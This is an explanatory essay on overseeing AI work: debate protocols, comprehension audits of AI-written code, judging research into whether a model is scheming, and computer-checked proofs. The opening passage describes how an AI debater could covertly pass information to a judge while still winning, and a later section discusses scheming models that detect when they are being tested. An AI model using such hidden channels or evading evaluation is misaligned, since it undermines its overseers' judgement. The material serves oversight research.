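Stronger debaters could also influence a judge even when the judge reaches the right verdict. A debater usually has several true arguments that would win, and Holland and colleagues point out that it can choose among them for its own reasons. Suppose two AIs debate whether a bridge is safe, and the one arguing that it is unsafe could win by citing either poor steel or poor welding. If it chooses to cite the steel, the judge reaches the right verdict but also comes to distrust the steel supplier.

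Holland and colleagues analyse this mathematically, using the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed. The debater must report probabilities to within a small tolerance. By shifting each report slightly in the same direction, it can pass the judge information about an unrelated matter without losing the debate, and the total amount of information grows with the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent check for small errors that persist over many rounds. This limits the strategy, but it wouldn't stop the debater in the bridge example, whose statements were all true.

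## Human review of AI-written code, research and proofs

Critiques, search results, debates and reviewers' own skill can only improve decisions about work that someone looks at. AI laboratories now produce so much code and research that people examine much of it lightly or not at all.

### How much AI now writes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company delegating a growing share of AI development to its own models. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and internal systems, up from a few per cent in early 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that a typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a reasonable measure of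 how much a reviewer has to read, though a poor measure of useful work, because a long program may do the same job as a short one.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Google also attribute at least 75% of their new code to AI. In August 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general request. A person supervises, corrects and approves the work, but can do so without understanding the result.

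Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. These are individual remarks, and no leading laboratory publishes figures on how well its staff understand what their AI agents produce.

Research output is growing too. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about computer-checked mathematics, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in a single batch in October 2026. Checking one difficult proof can take mathematicians months.

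### Fewer comments per line

Bodkin and colleagues studied code review in open-source AI projects because outsiders can't see how laboratories review their private code. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI agents were writing much code, with the three quarters up to June 2026. The data covered 224 organisations and 54,000 to 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter.

| Pull requests | Share that another person reviewed | Human comments per 1,000 lines, compared with early 2024 |
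|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | about 80%, unchanged | 46% |
| Detected AI use | typically about 8 points lower | 36% |
| From accounts submitting huge numbers | below 30%, from about 50% | much lower |

The eight-point gap in the second row disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so it may come more from who uses AI than from how people treat AI-written code. The last row covers 42 accounts with at least 300 pull requests accepted in a single quarter. People reviewed about 40% of the pull requests from these accounts in projects that were active throughout the study.

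For ordinary contributors, then, people still review most changes but write far fewer comments per line. Over the same period, the amount of code from a typical regular contributor rose by 183%, to 2.8 times its earlier level. Multiplying 2.8 by 46% or 36% gives 1.3 or 1.0, which suggests that reviewers are writing about as many comments as before but spreading them over nearly three times as much code. This calculation is rough because the figures cover slightly different groups.

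Comments per line may have fallen because the code contains fewer mistakes or because AI reviewers now make the routine comments, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that human reviewers miss more flaws. The fall in the first row is also hard to interpret because the researchers could only detect AI use that left a trace, and some of the code in that row probably came from AI.

Reviewers who are short of time also take shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites a study in which experienced developers relied on an agent's plan to tell them what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These habits save a lot of reading, but reviewers who follow them miss departures from the plan and faults that the tests don't cover. Relying on agents may also weaken the skills that reviewers need to notice such problems.

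### Skill and coverage

Suppose a laboratory can afford to audit only some of its work. An auditor catches a flaw only if the flawed contribution is in the sample and the auditor then spots the problem. If auditors examine a random share s of contributions and spot a share d of the flaws they look at, the chance of catching at least one of n flawed contributions is

1 − (1 − s × d)ⁿ

With 20 flawed contributions, this gives:

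| Share audited | Flaws spotted when audited | Chance of at least one catch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 46% |
| 5% | 72% | 52% |
| 5% | 100% | 64% |
| 10% | 60% | 71% |

Raising the auditor's skill from 60% to 72% equals a gain of about 94 Elo points by the earlier conversion, or 11 months of AI progress at 100 points a year. It raises the chance of catching anything by only six percentage points, while doubling the audited share raises it by 25. Even a perfect auditor who examined 5% of the work would be less likely to catch anything than the original auditor examining 10%.

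In the formula, a 20% improvement in skill has the same effect as a 20% improvement in coverage. But an auditor who already spots 60% of flaws can improve by at most two-thirds, while coverage could grow twentyfold, from 5% to 100%. An aid that lets people work faster can therefore help more than one that makes them more accurate. If an aid raised the auditor's skill to 72% but made each audit a quarter longer, the audited share would fall from 5% to 4%, and the laboratory would be slightly worse off.

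Catching one flaw also leaves most of the others in place. In the first row of the table, the auditors catch an average of 0.6 of the 20 flawed contributions. This kind of sampling is most useful when the flaws have a common cause, such as a team that no longer reads its agents' code, because finding one flaw can then lead people to the rest.

### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing people's understanding as well as the code. In a comprehension audit, the people responsible for a piece of AI research have to explain it to independent experts. The work might be an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a model is trained, and could include hundreds of pull requests.

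The auditors first spend about two weeks learning how the laboratory works. They then follow its code changes, experiments and planned releases, and look for signs of declining attention, such as people spending less time on agents' output. They choose some contributions at random and others because they seem important or risky.

The auditors study a contribution before telling the team that they are auditing it. They then call a meeting at short notice, so that the team has little time to learn what it should already know. The meeting resembles the oral defence of a doctoral thesis and might last up to 90 minutes. Team members explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They can use an AI assistant to find and display files, but not to analyse the work or answer questions.

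Someone on the team must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work, though no one person has to know everything. The team needs to understand the design, the code and the research process thoroughly, and be quite familiar with the results. It doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the industry often can't either.

The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the laboratory has to pause any release that depends on the contribution until the team has closed the gap. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release anything, and the laboratory would have to withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal. The laboratory must not punish individuals for poor answers, partly because fear of punishment would encourage cheating.

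The number of audits depends on how common failures are and how confident the laboratory wants to be of finding at least one:

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

These numbers hardly depend on how much work the laboratory produces. If output grows tenfold and the failure rate stays at 10%, 22 random audits still give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. Sampling is therefore one of the few forms of human oversight that can keep up with rising volume, although it only detects that understanding is declining and doesn't check every contribution.

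The table's figures apply only if auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only 60%, the laboratory needs 38 audits instead of 22. If they recognise 72%, it needs 31. Raising recognition from 60% to 72% would therefore save seven audits, or about 320 hours of work, based on the time that Bodkin and colleagues estimate for a trial.

### Do audits slow work too much?

The proposed trial has 22 audits. Two auditors would work full-time for about three months, or roughly 1,000 hours in total. The laboratory's staff would spend about 150 hours, mostly in meetings, which is less than a third of one employee's working time over the same period. The 150 hours exclude the time to train the auditors and give them access.

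Most of the burden of an audit, however, falls outside the meetings. To pass, a team has to understand its work before approving it. An engineer who merges eight times as much code as in 2024 has an eighth as much time for each line, so the team may have to slow its agents down. A failed audit could also delay a major release while a competitor goes ahead.

This effort is hard to justify if AI reviewers already find more faults than people do. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI review to be good enough to replace human understanding. They also argue that competing laboratories should face the same requirement, ideally by law, so that none of them gains by dropping it. Their position is more convincing for a system that controls what AI agents can access than for code that sets the colour of a button, and letting auditors choose riskier contributions directs some of the effort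 to where it is most useful.

People may also pay more attention if they know they might have to explain their work. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. But no laboratory has yet tried comprehension audits, so nobody knows whether they would change behaviour or whether two auditors would give the same grades. Even a team that understands a design well can miss a bug in it.

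### Research that stays hard to judge in parts

When a person can't judge a large task as a whole, the usual remedy is to divide it into smaller ones. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this may not be enough for some of the most important research on AI safety. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether its next model is scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of its own. AI agents run hundreds of experiments, and someone has to combine the results into an overall probability that the model is scheming.

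Some of the smaller tasks are easy to check, such as whether a program ran the experiment correctly. Others still require difficult judgement. For example, researchers might deliberately train a small model to scheme and find that a test detects it. Experts could read every line of that experiment and still disagree about how much it reveals about a much more capable model that may have started scheming on its own. Dividing up the work still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often that is true.

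Putting the parts back together causes another problem, because different experiments can be wrong for the same reason. Suppose ten experiments each have a one in five chance of giving a reassuring result even if the model is scheming. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrongly reassuring is about one in ten million. Now suppose all ten rely on one assumption about how models behave, and if that assumption is false, they will all look reassuring whatever the model is doing. If the assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance of being misled is at least 10%, about a million times higher than if the errors were independent.

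A reviewer could check all ten papers and find no mistake in any of them. An auditor could check whether the papers share an assumption, but only if someone has thought of that assumption. Shared assumptions may be harder to find in AI-written research, because agents built from the same model tend to share blind spots and can produce far more papers to compare. The agents may also make mistakes that human reviewers aren't used to looking for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model under evaluation that it is being tested.

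In most sciences, experiments eventually expose a mistake of this kind. Physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity changed their minds. But a laboratory that wrongly concludes a model is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that selecting and training judges, designing clearer interfaces and organising structured discussion would solve the problem, because they think human judgement has basic limits. They argue this without experimental evidence and don't estimate how large the remaining errors would be. Their point about shared assumptions is the most persuasive, because a reviewer who gets better at finding mistakes in individual papers may still miss the assumptions those papers share.

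One of their suggestions is to reduce the amount people have to read. An AI agent would periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies. Another agent would try to predict the original papers' conclusions from those studies alone, and its accuracy would show how much information the new studies had kept. People could then examine these few studies closely, but a summary that preserved the original conclusions would also preserve their mistakes.

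### What a proof checker verifies

Mathematics offers a much better way to save human reviewers' attention, because software can check proofs. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, checks that every step of a proof follows by fixed rules from definitions, earlier results and a few axioms (basic assumptions). The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and regardless of the proof's length.

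In August 2026, Claude used Lean to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which was 129 pages long, in 1995. Anthropic recounts that a reviewer found a critical gap in an earlier version after two months of checking. Wiles took a year to fix the gap.

Claude's version took 11 days and runs to about 13 million lines of Lean. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote none of the mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem. The AI agents divided the proof into 29,511 smaller theorems and checked one another's statements before trying to prove them, which caught several false ones early. A mistaken intermediate statement could waste the agents' time but couldn't make the final theorem wrong, because Lean's kernel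 would reject any invalid proof.

Nobody has to read the 13 million lines to trust the result, because a computer can check them. They would be hard to read, since the published files have no comments, many of the names are machine-made, and about two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeat one from another file. When the mathematician Kevin Buzzard tried to compile the proof on his own machine, it ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him a computer with 96 processor cores. The job takes about six hours on a machine of that size.

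In October, the AI company Axiom Math followed with a formal proof of a theorem about groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. For instance, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. The theorem classifies all the finite simple groups, the building blocks of every finite group. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that around 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is about 15,000 pages long. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

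*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports many small errors in the published work and 34 more noteworthy departures from it. It also describes a problem in a published argument for one major step, which the team avoided by taking another route. Human experts had relied on this body of work for decades, so the checker improved on careful human review as well as saving time.

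### What a person still has to read

A proof checker can verify that a proof supports its stated conclusion, but not that the conclusion is the one people meant. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this possible mismatch specification risk and leave it to the human to check.

Xena gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but allows a, b and c to be zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a properly written statement, though it would reject any proof of it. A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required a and b to be equal, the theorem would say only that twice an nth power is never another nth power. That is true and much easier to prove, and Lean would accept a correct proof of it even though the proof would not establish Fermat's Last Theorem.

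A person therefore has to check the statement and every definition it depends on. For Fermat's Last Theorem this is easy, because the statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. Anthropic also used a separate tool to confirm that the theorem Claude had proved matched a reference version.

The classification is harder, because its statement has to define all the groups on the list, including 26 exceptional ones. Xena counts about 5,600 lines of relevant definitions, and as of mid-November its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the exceptional groups. The proof is strong evidence that the definitions are right. If one of the exceptional groups were defined wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, and the theorem would probably be false and impossible to prove. However, this reasoning wouldn't reveal a mistake that made the theorem easier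 to prove.

Reading 5,600 lines is still manageable. It would take about 117 hours, or three working weeks, at the pace of the contractors who reviewed short programs in the CriticGPT experiment. At that pace, one person would need about 450 years to read all 43.1 million lines.

People also have to confirm what the proof assumes. An author can add an axiom to Lean, and in the worst case it could simply assert the theorem. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* advises checking that the proof uses only the standard axioms, that the whole project compiles, and that the computer checks the file with the main theorem. Software can do most of these checks once someone knows to ask for them.

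Skipping these steps can lead people to trust a proof for the wrong reason. OpenAI supplied Lean code with 290 of its October results, but Xena found that in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't said it did. For a paper on a problem open since 1960, the code proved one of its lesser results. A reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume Lean had checked the main theorem.

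The checker can have faults too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that let Lean accept a very short bogus proof of the theorem. Anthropic reduced this risk by running its proof through a second, independently written kernel.

### Which oversight tasks can use proofs

The same approach works for software when someone can state exactly what the program must do. A company could require that no payment leaves its account without an approval signed with a valid key. An AI could then write the program and a proof that it meets the requirement, and a person would read the requirement instead of the program. If the AI later rewrote the program for speed, it would have to supply a new proof, but the person would have nothing new to read.

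Many oversight tasks have no such requirement to write down, though some of them are still easy for people:

| Task | Can someone state exactly what counts as success? | Who or what can judge it? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Yes | A proof checker |
| Enforcing a rule about payments | Yes | A proof checker |
| Recognising a bus in a picture | No | Almost anyone |
| Deciding whether a test shows that a model is honest | No | Nobody reliably |

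A proof also covers only what the requirement mentions. The payment program could meet its requirement and still send money to a criminal who had tricked an employee into signing the approval. The company could add a rule about new recipients, but someone would first have to think of it.

People need to understand some proofs as well as know that they are correct. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean, requires contributors to understand everything an AI writes for them. By mid-2026 it had more than 2,600 open proposed changes. Anthropic expects that computer-checked proofs may be the only feasible way for mathematicians to keep up with AI-written results, but doesn't think they should replace explanations that people can read.

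For AI safety, proofs are most useful for properties that people can describe exactly, such as which files an agent can open. A laboratory could prove that it had correctly calculated a model's score on an honesty test, but a person would still have to judge whether a model with a high score would be honest outside the test.
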